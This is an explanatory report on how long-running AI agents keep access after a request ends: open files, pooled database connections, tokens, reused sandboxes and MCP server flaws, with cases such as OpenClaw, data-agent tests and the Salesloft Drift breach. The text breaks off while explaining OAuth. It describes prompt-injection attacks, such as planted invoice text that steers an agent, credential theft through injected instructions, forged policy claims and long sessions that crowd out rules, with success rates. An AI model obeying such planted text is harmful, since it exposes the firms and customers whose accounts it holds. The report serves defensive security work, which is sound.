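# Persistent access and retained permissions in long-running AI agents after a compromise

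## How an agent keeps access after a request ends

A long-running AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to work over hours, days or months and keeps some of its state between tasks. Companies and individuals use these agents to answer mail, maintain code, query databases and operate websites. Each job requires access to some system, and that access often remains after the job ends. Anyone who then takes control of the agent or steals its credentials gets the same access.

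A request is one piece of work that someone gives an agent, from the instruction to the reply. Retained access is any ability to read or act that the agent keeps after the request that needed it ends. Researchers have not settled on a name for it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call it "residual authority" in *When Consent Outlives Context*, while another paper is titled *Lingering Authority* (2026).

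### What keeps an agent running

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in a program that sends the model an instruction and a list of tools. The program runs whichever tool the model picks and returns the result, repeating this until the model gives its final reply. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an account of the company's hosted agent service, calls this loop the harness and separates it from the sandbox, a walled-off environment where the agent runs code and edits files. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which many agents use, as a standard for how agents discover and call external tools.

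A runtime is the software that keeps an agent's loop running. It organises the work into sessions, which are bounded runs that each have their own working context and may contain many requests. Amazon's cloud business gives every session its own small virtual machine, according to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*. The machine keeps running between requests and by default stops after 15 idle minutes or eight hours in total. The session remains valid after the machine stops, so the next request starts a new machine under the same session. *Amazon launches runtime instances for Bedrock agents* (Tarre, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Amazon added a service in which several agents run together, with shared sessions of up to 14 days. Users can also run an agent themselves. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, the personal agent OpenClaw has a single long-lived process that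 holds all of its messaging connections, including WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram.

An agent can keep access without running continuously. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, defines an agent as "always-on" if its behaviour depends on state from before the current task. An agent that runs for five minutes every night qualifies if the previous night's token still works.

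Developers leave access open for ordinary reasons, most obviously speed. Logging in to a database or starting a virtual machine takes time, and a program can avoid the wait by reusing an open connection or a running machine. Speed does not always require retained access, though. When Anthropic's engineers stopped building an environment in advance for every session and built one only on demand, the median wait for the model's first output fell by roughly 60 percent. Retained access is also convenient, because people tire of logging in and of approving the same action twice. Scheduled work is the strongest reason, since an agent that reconciles accounts at three in the morning has nobody to ask for a password. Zhang and colleagues identify such agents as the most dependent on stored authorization.

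### Five kinds of retained access

A file handle is the reference a program receives when it opens a file, and it lets the program read or write without another permission check. According to Columbia University's lecture slides *File Permissions*, operating systems mostly check permission only when a program opens a file, for efficiency, so changing the permissions later usually does not stop a program that already has the file open, though some network file systems are exceptions. The handle lasts until the program closes it or exits. On Linux, it keeps working even if someone removes the file's name from the folder (Linux manual, *open(2)*).

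Programs that query a database often use a connection pool, a set of connections that stay open and serve one request after another. The database checks the password once, when a connection opens, and then checks each query against the rights of the account that logged in. Changing the password does not affect connections that are already open. They last until they time out or the program or an administrator closes them. A US defence security rule for PostgreSQL, which ATO Pathways reproduces, therefore has administrators terminate a user's connection to force a fresh login.

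A program calls an online service with an access token, a credential that is usually short-lived. On each call, the service checks that the token is valid and covers the action. The token depends on a grant, which is the user's recorded consent for an application to use an account within stated limits. The token stops working when it expires or is revoked. Revocation means making a credential, grant or approval stop working before it would expire. Many agents also hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens without the user present, so access can last longer than any single access token.

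A browser context is a browser's separate store of cookies and site data, which keeps it logged in to websites. The website checks the cookie with every page it serves, and the login ends when the user logs out or the site lets it lapse. AWS's agent browser has a default time limit of 15 minutes (*Session management*), but a limit on the browser does not by itself cancel a login on another company's website. *AuthorityLens* (2026), a collection of test tasks for agents, includes one in which the agent has to delete a cookie from the browser context while the token on the server stays in place. That browser no longer sends the cookie, but an earlier copy of it would presumably still open the account.

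A saved approval is a rule stored when a user allows an action. Whenever the agent later attempts an action, its own software checks the rule and, if the action matches, lets it run without asking the user. The rule does not open a connection. It lasts until the user deletes it or, in some products, until the session or project ends.

In the survey by Ding and colleagues, the first four kinds belong under "tool and credential state", which covers tokens, the limits on them, device permissions and live handles. Saved approvals fall under "policy and permission state", along with consent and role assignments. Ding and colleagues stress that tool and credential state is not memory. Wiping what an agent remembers about a customer therefore does not affect the token for that customer's account. They name two typical failures, a token that outlives the consent behind it and a permission for one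 operation that the agent reuses for another. They also warn that an agent that restarts from a saved checkpoint may repeat a call in slightly different form and so use the same authorization twice.

The survey's counts suggest that the subject has had little attention. Only 72 of the 435 works deal with what authorizes stored state to influence an action, and 27 offer a way to roll state back. The survey found almost nothing on retiring a token once its authority has lapsed, or on recording which credential permitted which action. These proportions are rough, because the survey describes its corpus as an overview of the field rather than a complete count.

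### How an attacker gets hold of the access

Compromises of agents come in three kinds, and they call for different remedies.

An attacker can steer the agent, usually by prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need a password or token, because the agent does the work with its own tools. An attacker can also copy a credential and use it from another computer, without further involving the agent. Or the attacker can breach the host, meaning the machine that runs the agent or the vendor that stores its credentials, and take whatever is there.

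Closing the session is a sensible response to a steered agent because it stops the agent's loop, discards the working context containing the injected text, and ends the process along with its open handles and connections. However, *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) examines injected text that survives in stored state and returns in a later session. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) also warns that permissions may stay valid across several sessions and be used for operations the user did not foresee.

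Closing the session may not end access through a copied credential. A mail service accepts a valid token even if the agent that first obtained it is no longer running, so a copy works until the token expires or someone revokes it. A copied refresh token can remain usable for a long time.

An attacker who can steer an agent can sometimes also copy its credentials. In Anthropic's earlier design, the code that the model wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so injected text only had to get the model to read its own environment. An attacker could then use the stolen tokens to open new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic judged that limiting each token's permissions would not be enough, because that relies on a guess about what a capable model cannot do with a limited token. Instead, it moved the credentials out of the model's reach. Tokens for external tools are now stored in a vault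 outside the sandbox, and a separate proxy fetches them and makes the calls. A steered agent can still misuse the proxy during its session, but it has no token to leak.

A breached host is worse than either, because the intruder can wait for the next session and collect whatever access that session opens. If the host belongs to a vendor, it may store credentials for many customers. Those customers cannot close anything on the host, so they have to revoke their credentials at the services that accept them.

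### Measuring the damage

Cases as different as a stray file handle and a vendor breach can be compared by reach, duration and sharing. Reach is what the access lets its holder read, change, send or pay. Duration is how long the access stays usable after the request that needed it, and what ends it. Sharing is how many users or sessions depend on the same access. It is low for a token to one person's calendar. It is high for the single database account that *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) found in many deployments, because every user's questions pass through that account and the database cannot tell users apart.

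Suppose a small firm runs one agent in an eight-hour session, and each request takes an hour. At nine the agent answers customer mail, at ten it fixes a bug in the firm's code, and at eleven it reviews unpaid invoices in the billing system. One invoice contains injected instructions, and the agent follows them.

If the runtime has closed each access after use, the agent can reach only billing at that point. Even then, the attacker may read what customers owe and perhaps issue refunds. If all three have stayed open, the attacker can also read the mailbox, write to customers from the firm's real address and alter the code that the firm ships. Access to billing and the mailbox together is worse than access to each separately, because a false payment demand is far more convincing when it quotes a genuine invoice and comes from the firm's real address.

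| Compromise at eleven o'clock | Each access closed after use | All three left open |
|---|---|---|
| Steered agent | Billing, until the request or session ends | Mail, code and billing, until the session ends |
| Copied credentials | Billing, until expiry or revocation | Mail, code and billing, each until its own expiry or revocation |
| Breached host | Billing, and whatever later requests open | Mail, code and billing at once, and whatever later requests open |

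If each access is open for one hour, an intruder has three access-hours a day in which to take something. If all three stay open until the session stops at five o'clock, mail is open for eight hours, code for seven and billing for six, for a total of 21 access-hours. The agent has no work during the last five hours of the session, but an intruder could still reach all three. If ten employees share the mailbox, any damage involving mail affects all ten, no matter who sent the request at eleven.

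Closing access does less than the table might suggest. First, the agent's working context may still contain the mail it read at nine, even after the mailbox is closed. Second, access is closed only if nothing usable remains on the host. If the agent drops its mail token but the vendor keeps the refresh token, an attacker who breaches the vendor can reopen the mailbox.

### Minimal when given, excessive later

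The version of the example with everything open violates the principle of least privilege. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and user should operate with the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This is simplest to apply to a program that has one job. An agent has a succession of jobs, and the privileges it needs change with every request. In the example, the agent needed its mailbox permission at nine o'clock but still held it at eleven, when it no longer did. Zhang and colleagues call this a blind spot in least privilege, because a permission can be minimal when the user grants it and excessive once the context that justified it has gone.

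Retained access has been compared to a known type of programming error, the time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) defines this as a flaw in which a program checks some property of an object and then acts as if the property still held, when it no longer does. In the paper's standard example, a privileged program confirms that a user may write to a file and then opens the file by name. If the name has come to refer to the system's password file in between, the program writes there. An attacker can exploit the flaw only if there is an interval between check and use and the attacker can change the relevant facts during it. Between two neighbouring steps of a program, the interval is tiny, and the attacker has to make the change within it. Retained access lengthens the interval to hours or months, and the attacker no longer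 has to time a change, because the user changes the facts by moving on to the next request.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of this flaw in agents built on language models. It used 66 realistic tasks in which an agent might validate a file or a service's reply and then act after the material had changed. Its three countermeasures together cut the rate of vulnerable runs only from 12 to 8 percent. A later study, reviewed in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, found the same flaw in ten open-source browser agents. In both studies, the data change between the agent's check and its action. Retained access differs because the reason for giving the agent access has lapsed, even though the data may not have changed.

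That difference affects the choice of remedy. Bishop and Dilger treat file handles as part of the solution, because a handle stays bound to one file, whereas an attacker can redirect a name. The same binding lets a handle keep working after permission is withdrawn. More frequent checks would help there, and Saltzer and Schroeder called for a check on every access, with any remembered result updated when someone's authority changes. But a mail service already checks the agent's token on every call. The token passes at eleven o'clock because it is still valid, and the service has no information about whether the mail request is over. Only the agent's runtime has that information, so the runtime has to give up the access or ask the service to revoke it. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that withdrawing access immediately can severely disrupt someone who is still using it. An agent that needs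 the mailbox again at noon will have to log in again, and someone may have to be there to approve the login.

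## Open files, running processes and reused sandboxes in local agents

A local agent runs on its user's computer and can usually do whatever the user can do there. OpenClaw is a widely used example that people install as a finished program. It can run shell commands, edit files, control a browser and send messages. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited its source code in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*. They say two other agents, Nanobot and PicoClaw, have the same design, but they scanned only OpenClaw.

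### The audit of OpenClaw

The audit covers the code between the model and the computer. This code builds the prompt, interprets the model's reply, picks a tool and checks permission. Zhang, Li and colleagues point out that each of these stages runs with the full privileges of the user who launched the agent. There is no internal boundary to contain a fault, so a mistake in the part that loads add-ons can be as serious as one in the part that runs shell commands. The privileges also last as long as the process does. If the small firm in the earlier example used such an agent, an intruder who exploited a flaw at eleven o'clock could read the files the agent needed at nine, as well as files no request had ever needed.

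That conclusion follows from the architecture and does not depend on how many bugs the audit found. The researchers collected the 602 security advisories that the OpenClaw project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, almost six a day, and recovered the vulnerable code for 446 of them. Of these, 12 were rated critical and 134 high. The most common type (77 cases) was authorization bypass, in which a program fails to check properly whether someone may do what they ask. Developers had already fixed these flaws, so the total shows how often the runtime has failed, and perhaps also how many people were looking for failures, but not how many flaws remain open.

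The researchers then wrote search rules for two tools that examine source code without running it. They derived the rules from 229 advisories published before April and tested them on 217 later ones. With their standard rules, the tools found 22 and 14 percent of the later flaws, and adding the new rules raised this to 67 and 75 percent. This measure is generous because it counts a flaw as found if the tool flagged anything in a file that the fix changed. On OpenClaw's full code in June 2026, the two tools flagged 3,473 and 3,756 places. A reviewer checked 50 of them, and only six matched the weakness that the rule described, including a sandbox mode that is off by default.

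A count of flaws also leaves out access that the developers intended. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports a separate scan of OpenClaw that produced 680 raw findings. The scanner classed 615 of them as likely false positives, mostly because they concerned the privileges of extensions, which OpenClaw trusts by design. Under that design, an extension with full access to the user's account is not a bug, so no advisory will appear for it.

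*SudoBench* (2026) examined OpenClaw and three related runtimes and found only coarse checks, on whether a message may reach the agent and whether a tool is reserved for the owner. None of the four checked tool calls against the user's permissions or the source of the text that prompted them, so anyone who gets past the coarse checks gets nearly all of the agent's access. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes one-click attacks that stole an OpenClaw authentication token, which let the attacker take full control of the agent and run code on the victim's computer.

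Other long-running software has avoided this. According to course notes from Rutgers University, the developers of OpenSSH, a login server on nearly every Unix machine, split it in 2002 into a small part with high privileges and a larger part that handles everything from the network without those privileges. Six weeks later someone found a remotely exploitable bug in the server, but on systems that used the split, it kept attackers from gaining higher privileges.

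### One open file, step by step

The steps below show why a file handle keeps working after the file's owner withdraws permission. Suppose Ana, a finance manager, owns a salary file on a shared office server, and the finance group may read it. Ben belongs to that group and runs an agent under his own account.

1. At nine o'clock Ben asks for the total salary bill, and the agent's process asks to open the file for reading. The kernel, the core of the operating system, sees that Ben does not own the file but belongs to its group. It applies the group's permissions, which allow reading.
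2. The kernel creates a record of the open file, which includes the current position in it and the fact that the process may only read. It gives the process a small number that leads to this record. That number is the file handle.
3. The agent replies at ten past nine, but its program does not close the file.
4. At ten o'clock Ana withdraws the group's permission. This changes the permissions stored with the file and leaves the kernel's record of the open file as it was.
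5. At half past ten the process reads through the handle. The kernel consults its record, which still allows reading, and returns the salaries. If the process tried to open the file again by name, the kernel would check the new permissions and refuse.

If Ana adds next year's salaries to the same file, the handle gives access to those too. If her spreadsheet program instead saves a new file under the old name, the handle still leads to the old one. Deleting the file would not help either, because the system frees the storage only when the last handle closes. Ana cannot close Ben's handle, so Ben or an administrator has to end the process. According to the Linux manual's *chmod(2)*, her permission change would have worked at once on NFS, a network file system whose server checks access.

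A file handle left open poses a fairly narrow danger. A tool that reads a whole file normally closes it straight away, and a model steered by an attacker will usually request files by name, which triggers a new permission check. The open handle mainly helps an attacker who can run code inside the process, or inside another process that has a copy of the handle. File permissions offer even less protection on a personal computer, because the agent runs as the owner of most of the files. It can reopen them, and if its read permission is removed, it can restore it. The agent's user account therefore gives an attacker much more lasting access there than any open handle does.

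### What child processes inherit

Agents often start other programs, for example to install software or run tests. Each runs as a child process and by default inherits much from its parent.

On Linux, a new child process gets copies of its parent's file handles, which point to the same kernel records. According to the Linux manual, these copies stay open by default even when the child starts running a different program. A developer can mark a handle to close when the child switches programs, and some languages, including Python, now do this automatically. Without the mark, a long test run that Ben's agent started at five past nine would still have its own open handle on the salary file after the agent's handle was closed.

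A child process also receives a copy of its parent's environment variables, which are named values that a running program can read. Developers often use them to supply passwords and service keys. Unless the agent removes a key before starting the child, the child gets a copy, and deleting the key from the parent later does not affect that copy.

Finally, the child process runs under the same user account, so it can open any file the user can, including those where other programs store their tokens. Careful programming can stop the child from inheriting handles and keys, but limiting its access to the user's files requires a separate account or a sandbox.

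A child process can also keep running after the request is finished. Suppose an agent building a web page starts a small server so that the user can preview it. The server keeps running after the agent replies and the user moves on, and it may continue even after the agent's own process exits. Closing the session is therefore enough to stop a steered agent only if it also stops the processes that the agent started.

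How much a sandbox covers matters for the same reason. Anthropic offers several sandboxes for its coding agent, Claude Code. One confines shell commands and their child processes, while another confines the whole program, including its file tools and MCP servers. *Auditable Agents* found OpenClaw extensions that start child processes outside any sandbox.

### Three places to run an agent

The simplest arrangement is one long-lived process on the user's machine. OpenClaw runs this way by default, with its sandbox mode off. Even with the sandbox on, the gateway, which is the process with the messaging connections, runs outside it. The user can also allow particular tools to run outside the sandbox.

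With the sandbox on, OpenClaw normally runs tools in a container, an isolated set of processes and files that shares the host's kernel. By default it creates one container per agent, so files and running processes left by one session can still be there in later ones. It can also be set to use a separate container for each session or a single container shared across sessions. Each of these options can limit what the agent reaches on the host. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes an OpenClaw variant in which the agent cannot change its own configuration and a separate gateway blocks unauthorized connections and credential exposure. These measures reduce what a compromised agent can reach, but reusing a container still makes the compromise last longer.

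Containers are also weak protection between agents on the same machine. AWS's Bedrock AgentCore service has an option called Instances, which hosts agents in sessions of up to 14 days. According to AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances*, neither containers nor ordinary processes form a security boundary between agents that share an instance, and any code on the instance can read every agent's credentials. AWS tells customers to put agents together only if they trust all of them.

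AgentCore's standard option runs each session in its own small virtual machine. According to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings*, a developer can set the machine's idle limit and total limit anywhere between one minute and eight hours. The defaults are 15 minutes idle and eight hours in total. Each request restarts the idle timer but not the total timer. A background task also counts as activity if the agent's code reports that it is busy, so a machine can keep running after its last request until it reaches its total limit. When the machine stops, AWS terminates all of it, clears its memory and deletes any files on its disk that the developer has not chosen to keep.

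The table shows how long three leftovers from a finished request would last.

| Left over | Process on the user's machine | Reused container | Virtual machine per session (AgentCore defaults) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preview server | Until someone stops it or restarts the computer | Until someone stops it or the container | Until the machine stops, at most eight hours after it started |
| A downloaded customer list | Until someone deletes it | Until someone deletes it or the container | Until the machine stops |
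| A token that an attacker has copied | Until expiry or revocation | Until expiry or revocation | Until expiry or revocation |

Of the three, the virtual machine clears up best. If the session continues on a new machine, that machine's disk is clean by default. However, AWS's *Persist session state across stop/resume with a filesystem configuration (Preview)* describes an optional folder that carries over. AWS deletes the folder's contents after 14 days without a request, or when the developer updates the agent's version. Ana's precaution at ten o'clock would have no effect in that folder, because changing a file's permissions there doesn't block even new attempts to open it. The agent is the machine's only user, and every access check succeeds.

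A new machine also starts with the same access to AWS services as the old one. The agent works under an execution role, an AWS identity with a fixed set of permissions, and AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that any code in the machine can obtain the role's credentials. The runtime's settings cannot narrow the role's permissions for a single request, but AWS notes that an agent can ask for temporary credentials with tighter limits. If a developer gives the role access to both mail archives and billing records, every session gets access to both, even if its machine runs only briefly.

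Keeping sessions apart also depends partly on the customer, because AWS does not check that a session belongs to the user whose request carries its identifier. If a company sends all its users' requests through one AWS identity and lets them supply their own session identifiers, one user can enter another's session, even though the sessions run in separate virtual machines.

### What destroying a sandbox leaves in place

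Destroying a sandbox stops its processes and closes their handles but, like closing a session, does not revoke a token that an attacker has already copied. AWS's logs record the use of a stolen role credential under the role's own name, so it looks like the agent's work. The detection rule in detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime* therefore flags a role that suddenly calls services it has not used before. The rule can raise a false alarm when a developer connects the agent to a new service, and it would presumably miss a thief who used only the agent's usual services.

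Changes on outside services also remain. Customers still have the false invoices, altered code is still in the firm's repository, and a refund has left the account. Some changes create new access. If an intruder used the agent to add a user to the billing system, that user can still log in after the agent, its sandbox and its original token are gone. Scheduled tasks and memory files stored outside the sandbox can also bring the intruder's instructions into a later session.

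Someone then has to find and reverse each change at the service where it was made. Destroying the sandbox can make this harder because it also deletes any record kept only there. AWS keeps some logs outside the virtual machine, including who called the agent and which commands callers ran through AgentCore's command interface. For mail, code and payments, the firm needs those services' own logs.

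## One database connection shared by many users of a data agent

Giving each session its own virtual machine separates users' files and processes, but not their data if every machine logs in to the same database with the same account. Many data agents are set up this way. They answer questions asked in ordinary language by writing and running database queries. If an analyst asks the agent to find odd results in the fourth quarter, it might query several tables, run Python on the results and return a chart.

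### Six systems and 3,075 tests

*Data Agents Under Attack* tested four open-source data agents (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) and two commercial services, Databricks Genie Code and Google's BigQuery agent. The researchers identified eight weaknesses, derived 14 attack techniques and wrote 25 test attacks for each technique. In some tests they planted text in table cells or uploaded files, and in others they posed as a dishonest employee asking the agent a series of questions. The simulated attackers could not alter the agent's code or the database software. BigQuery's agent runs only SQL, the standard language for database queries, so it faced 275 of the 350 attacks. Reruns of DB-GPT with three other language models brought the total to 3,075 tests.

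No system blocked every attack. When a planted document contradicted the database, the attack succeeded in 80 percent of tests on Databricks and 84 percent on BigQuery, the two commercial services. When a forged policy file contradicted another policy document, the attack succeeded in 80 and 88 percent of tests, respectively. Both services did much better against the four techniques that concern who may see which data.

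| Attack | Open-source agents (lowest to highest success rate) | Databricks | BigQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long session pushes the rules out of the model's attention | 0–64% | 0% | 24% |
| Planted text claims wider access rights | 24–56% | 0% | 0% |
| The user combines answers that are each permitted | 8–44% | 0% | 12% |
| The agent combines permitted answers itself | 20–40% | 4% | 12% |

In 8 to 19 percent of attempts to hijack an open-source agent, the effect carried over into later turns of the same session. Many of the study's low figures for open-source agents are due to DataInterpreter, which often failed to connect to the database.

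### What the database can check

A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. If a data agent uses one service account for all its users, that account needs every right that any of them needs. The database checks each query against those combined rights, and the agent does not pass along the user's name. In the researchers' example, a user asks for a guide to the tax tables with sample rows from each, and the agent returns personal records from a table that the user's own account cannot open. This can happen without a bug or injected text. The database's log also shows the same account for every query, so investigators have to use the agent's records to find out who asked.

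Developers can write a rule in the agent's instructions that limits which data each user may see. The model processes that rule as text, along with the user's question and any query results, and usually follows it. If it doesn't, nothing else stops the query. Database permissions are enforced outside the model, so the database rejects a forbidden query whatever text led the model to send it.

Written rules failed in two ways in the tests. In one, the attacker asked harmless questions until the accumulated results crowded out the rule, then asked for something the agent would have refused earlier. In the other, text in the data claimed that the user had wider rights, and the agent accepted the claim. The choice of model mattered a good deal. On DB-GPT, the forged claims worked in 24 percent of tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 and in none of the 25 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The zero is weak evidence,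 because even if the attacks had been a random sample, which they were not, it would be compatible with a true rate of about 11 percent.

Databricks often cited its policy when it refused, and the researchers conclude that developers should keep such rules in the model's context throughout a session. That seems sensible, but Databricks also had its own access controls, so the tests cannot separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the permissions.

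The study does not measure the shared account on its own either. It scores that weakness through the forged claims and the combined answers, which also depend on other weaknesses. Its test databases used SQLite, which has no user accounts, so the open-source agents had no database permissions to bypass. The rates for these agents measure how often they broke a written rule that no database permission enforced.

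### Answers that are harmless one at a time

Even with proper permissions on each query, a user could combine permitted answers to learn something he isn't allowed to see. Suppose an employee may see tax totals but no individual's tax. He asks for the total across all regions and gets 5,200,000, then asks for the total without the North region and gets 5,150,000. If the North has a single taxpayer, he now knows that person paid 50,000. A check that looks at one query at a time would not block either query, because each is allowed on its own.

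The agent makes this easier because it keeps earlier results in its working context and can plan the queries itself. In one version of the test, the attacker stated only a broad aim, and the agent divided it into permitted queries and combined the answers. *Data Agents Under Attack* therefore calls for controls that track what an agent has disclosed over a whole session. It mentions minimum group sizes, limits on the number of queries, and differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to results. A minimum group size would not help in the tax example, since both totals cover many people, but noise large enough to hide one person's payment would.

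Tracking a single session is also not enough, because the employee could ask for one total today and the other tomorrow. Catching that requires a record of what each person has learned across sessions, which the database cannot supply if all users connect through the same service account.

### How a pool can pass on a customer's identity

Suppose a software company offers a data agent to many customers and keeps all their invoices in one table. It protects the table with row-level security, a database feature that limits each query to the rows a rule allows. This rule allows a row only if the customer on the invoice matches the "current customer" setting on the connection. The connections come from a pool, so different users can share the same one.

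1. **Login.** The agent's program opens ten connections with the service account.
2. **Lending.** Customer A asks for unpaid invoices, and the pool lends that request connection four.
3. **Session settings.** The program sets the current customer to A. The model's query asks for all unpaid invoices, and the database returns only A's. Databases call this a session setting, but it lasts as long as the connection is open, which may be far longer than the agent's session.
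4. **Return.** The program hands the connection back, and the pool keeps it open.
5. **Reset.** The pool clears the setting before it lends the connection again.

Suppose A's query times out, and the program's error-handling code returns connection four without resetting it. Customer B then requests a weekly report, a newer feature whose developer forgot to make it set the current customer. If the report uses connection four, B receives A's invoices, because row-level security correctly filters for the customer set on the connection, which is still A.

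The leak happens only when the pool fails to reset a connection and a later request doesn't set its own customer. If the pool has reset the connection, no current customer is set and the weekly report comes back empty. B's report is therefore usually blank but occasionally contains another customer's invoices, which makes the fault hard to reproduce. The wrong setting remains on connection four until another request changes it or the connection closes.

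### Three remedies and their costs

The most thorough remedy is to give each customer separate database credentials. B's request then logs in with an account that can read only B's rows, and it cannot reuse a connection that A opened. This also solves the problem of the over-privileged account. However, it requires more connections and administration. With 500 customers and two connections each, the company needs 1,000 open connections instead of ten. The PostgreSQL database runs a separate process for every connection and by default allows about 100. The program could close each connection after use, but then every request would have to wait for a login. Someone also has to create and remove the accounts. If the agent works at night, its host has to store the credentials, and the company has to revoke all 500 after a breach.

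A method that uses fewer resources keeps the service account and sets the identity for each transaction, a group of database operations that succeed or fail together. The program names the customer at the start, and the database clears the setting when the transaction ends, even if it ends in an error. In the example, the database would have cleared A's identity when A's abandoned query ended. Every request has to run inside a transaction, and a long analysis occupies its connection until it finishes. Each table also needs a correct row-level security rule. PostgreSQL normally exempts a table's owner from these rules, so they have no effect if the agent logs in with the account that created the tables.

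The easiest change is to make the pool itself reset every connection when a request returns it, and close any connection it cannot reset. Error-handling code can then no longer skip the reset. Each reset adds an exchange with the database, and a full reset also discards temporary tables and prepared queries that the next request might have reused. Resetting connections does not reduce the service account's rights.

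These remedies differ more under a deliberate attack. The leak in the example is a bug in which chance decided whose invoices B received, and a forced reset would have prevented it. But a reset would hardly hinder an attacker who steers the agent during B's request, because that attacker doesn't depend on state left over from earlier requests. Separate credentials limit the attacker to B's rows. Setting the identity for each transaction does the same, provided the model's own SQL cannot change the setting. In PostgreSQL it often can, unless the program blocks such statements. An intruder who has breached the host can name any customer or use any credentials stored there.

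A bug and a takeover also require different responses. After a bug, the company has to correct the code, close the affected connections and work out who received what. Revoking B's credentials would achieve nothing. After a takeover, the company has to revoke the credentials that the attacker could use and treat everything the attacker could read as exposed. The distinction can be unclear, since a customer who notices the occasional wrong report might request it repeatedly to collect other firms' invoices.

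### Tool servers that share one object

An MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents, can mix up its clients even when no database is involved. In February 2026, the maintainers of MCP's TypeScript SDK, a library for building such servers, disclosed two flaws of this kind. Their advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), concerns servers that reuse one in-memory object for several clients.

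One flaw involves the transport, the object that carries messages to and from a client and records which connection each numbered request came from. The SDK's clients all number their requests from zero, so two of them can easily use the same number at once. If clients A and B both have a request number seven in progress, B's entry replaces A's, and A's answer goes to B. The other flaw arises when a developer attaches one server object to several transports. The server object tracks only the latest transport, so progress messages and questions meant for one user can reach another.

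Both flaws require clients to be active at the same time, while the pool in the earlier example leaked to whoever used it next. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), they affect versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 and have a severity of 7.1 out of 10. Servers that create a new server object and transport for each request or session are safe. Version 1.26.0 stops with an error when code tries to reuse these objects. Some servers got the flawed code through another package, mcp-handler. GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026) warns that clients of those servers could share authentication context as well as results. One client's request might then run with another's identity, which is potentially worse than a misdelivered answer.

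The maintainers' advisory does not report any victims, but Asana, which makes software for managing teams' work, had to warn customers about a leak in 2025. It released an MCP server on 1 May and on 4 June found a bug that could show users data from other organisations. In its notice to customers, quoted by UpGuard, Asana says it took the server down as soon as it discovered the flaw and then corrected the code. The bug seems to have been there from the start, so it was probably open for about five weeks. Asana notified customers on 16 June. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports Asana's estimate that the bug affected about 1,000 customers. The exposed material could include task details, comments and uploaded files, within the limits of each user's own permissions.

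The exposure came from a bug, not an outside attack, and the bug's exact cause is not public. Lyons, writing in *The Register*, found no details of the coding error in Asana's incident report. SANS's *NewsBites* attributes the exposure to incomplete enforcement of access controls. The bug may have involved a reused object or connection, but no published source confirms this.

### Sessions and authentication in MCP

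The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, dated 28 July 2026, has no sessions. Their removal is the first major change listed in the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) explains that sessions were removed because nobody could tell how long one would last. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop programs kept one open for as long as they ran, across every conversation in the window. Server developers were nonetheless attaching browsers, open files and database transactions to sessions.

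Authentication is optional under the Model Context Protocol specification. When a server reached over the web uses it, the protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to send an access token with every request and the server to check that the token is valid and was issued for that server. The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from passing that token on to another service, where it needs a separate one. If the server uses the same token or database account for all its users, the shared-account problem recurs between the server and that service or database.

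The March 2025 version of Model Context Protocol (2025), published before Asana's launch, already required a token with every request, even within a single session. The token establishes who is asking, but the server's code still has to apply that identity to every lookup.

Servers can still keep state between requests. They now do this by issuing a state handle, an identifier that the agent includes in later calls. In one of Alexander's examples, a tool connects to a database and returns a connection identifier for later queries. The identifier stays in the chat transcript, so a user who reopens an old conversation may be able to use the connection again. Alexander advises developers to state how long a handle lasts, for instance 24 hours without use, but the specification sets no limit.

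Anyone who finds the transcript also has the state handle. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore forbids servers from accepting the handle as proof of identity, and recommends storing the state under both the handle and the user's verified identity. A server without authentication can check only the handle, so Alexander recommends making it long, random and short-lived.

Removing sessions from the protocol does not prevent the TypeScript flaws. The maintainers' advisory says both are most common in servers that run without sessions, where a developer may create one server object at startup and use it for every client. Under the new rules, two clients may still give their requests the same number, so the server itself has to keep their connections separate.

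## The Salesloft Drift breach of 2025

In August 2025 an attacker used credentials stolen from Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, to get into the Salesforce accounts of many of its customers. Salesforce is an online service where companies keep their customer records. Many companies had connected it to Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent, which they put on their websites to talk to visitors and collect sales leads. Drift therefore had tokens for their Salesforce accounts, and the attacker stole those tokens and used them to copy the records.

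### How OAuth gives access without a password

Drift's tokens came from OAuth, the usual standard for letting one online service use an account on another. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains that without OAuth, users gave the application their password. The application had to store the password and could do almost anything the user could. To shut out one application, the user had to change the password, which shut out all the others too. OAuth instead gives each application its own credential with its own limits.

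Suppose Carla, a sales manager, wants to connect a chat agent to her firm's Salesforce account. The chat product sends her browser to Salesforce. She logs in there with her password, which the chat agent never receives, and a code from her phone. She then allows the chat agent to read and change customer records, which creates the grant. Salesforce sends her browser back with a short-lived code. The chat agent's server sends Salesforce this code and a client key, a secret that identifies the application, and gets back an access token and, usually, a refresh token.

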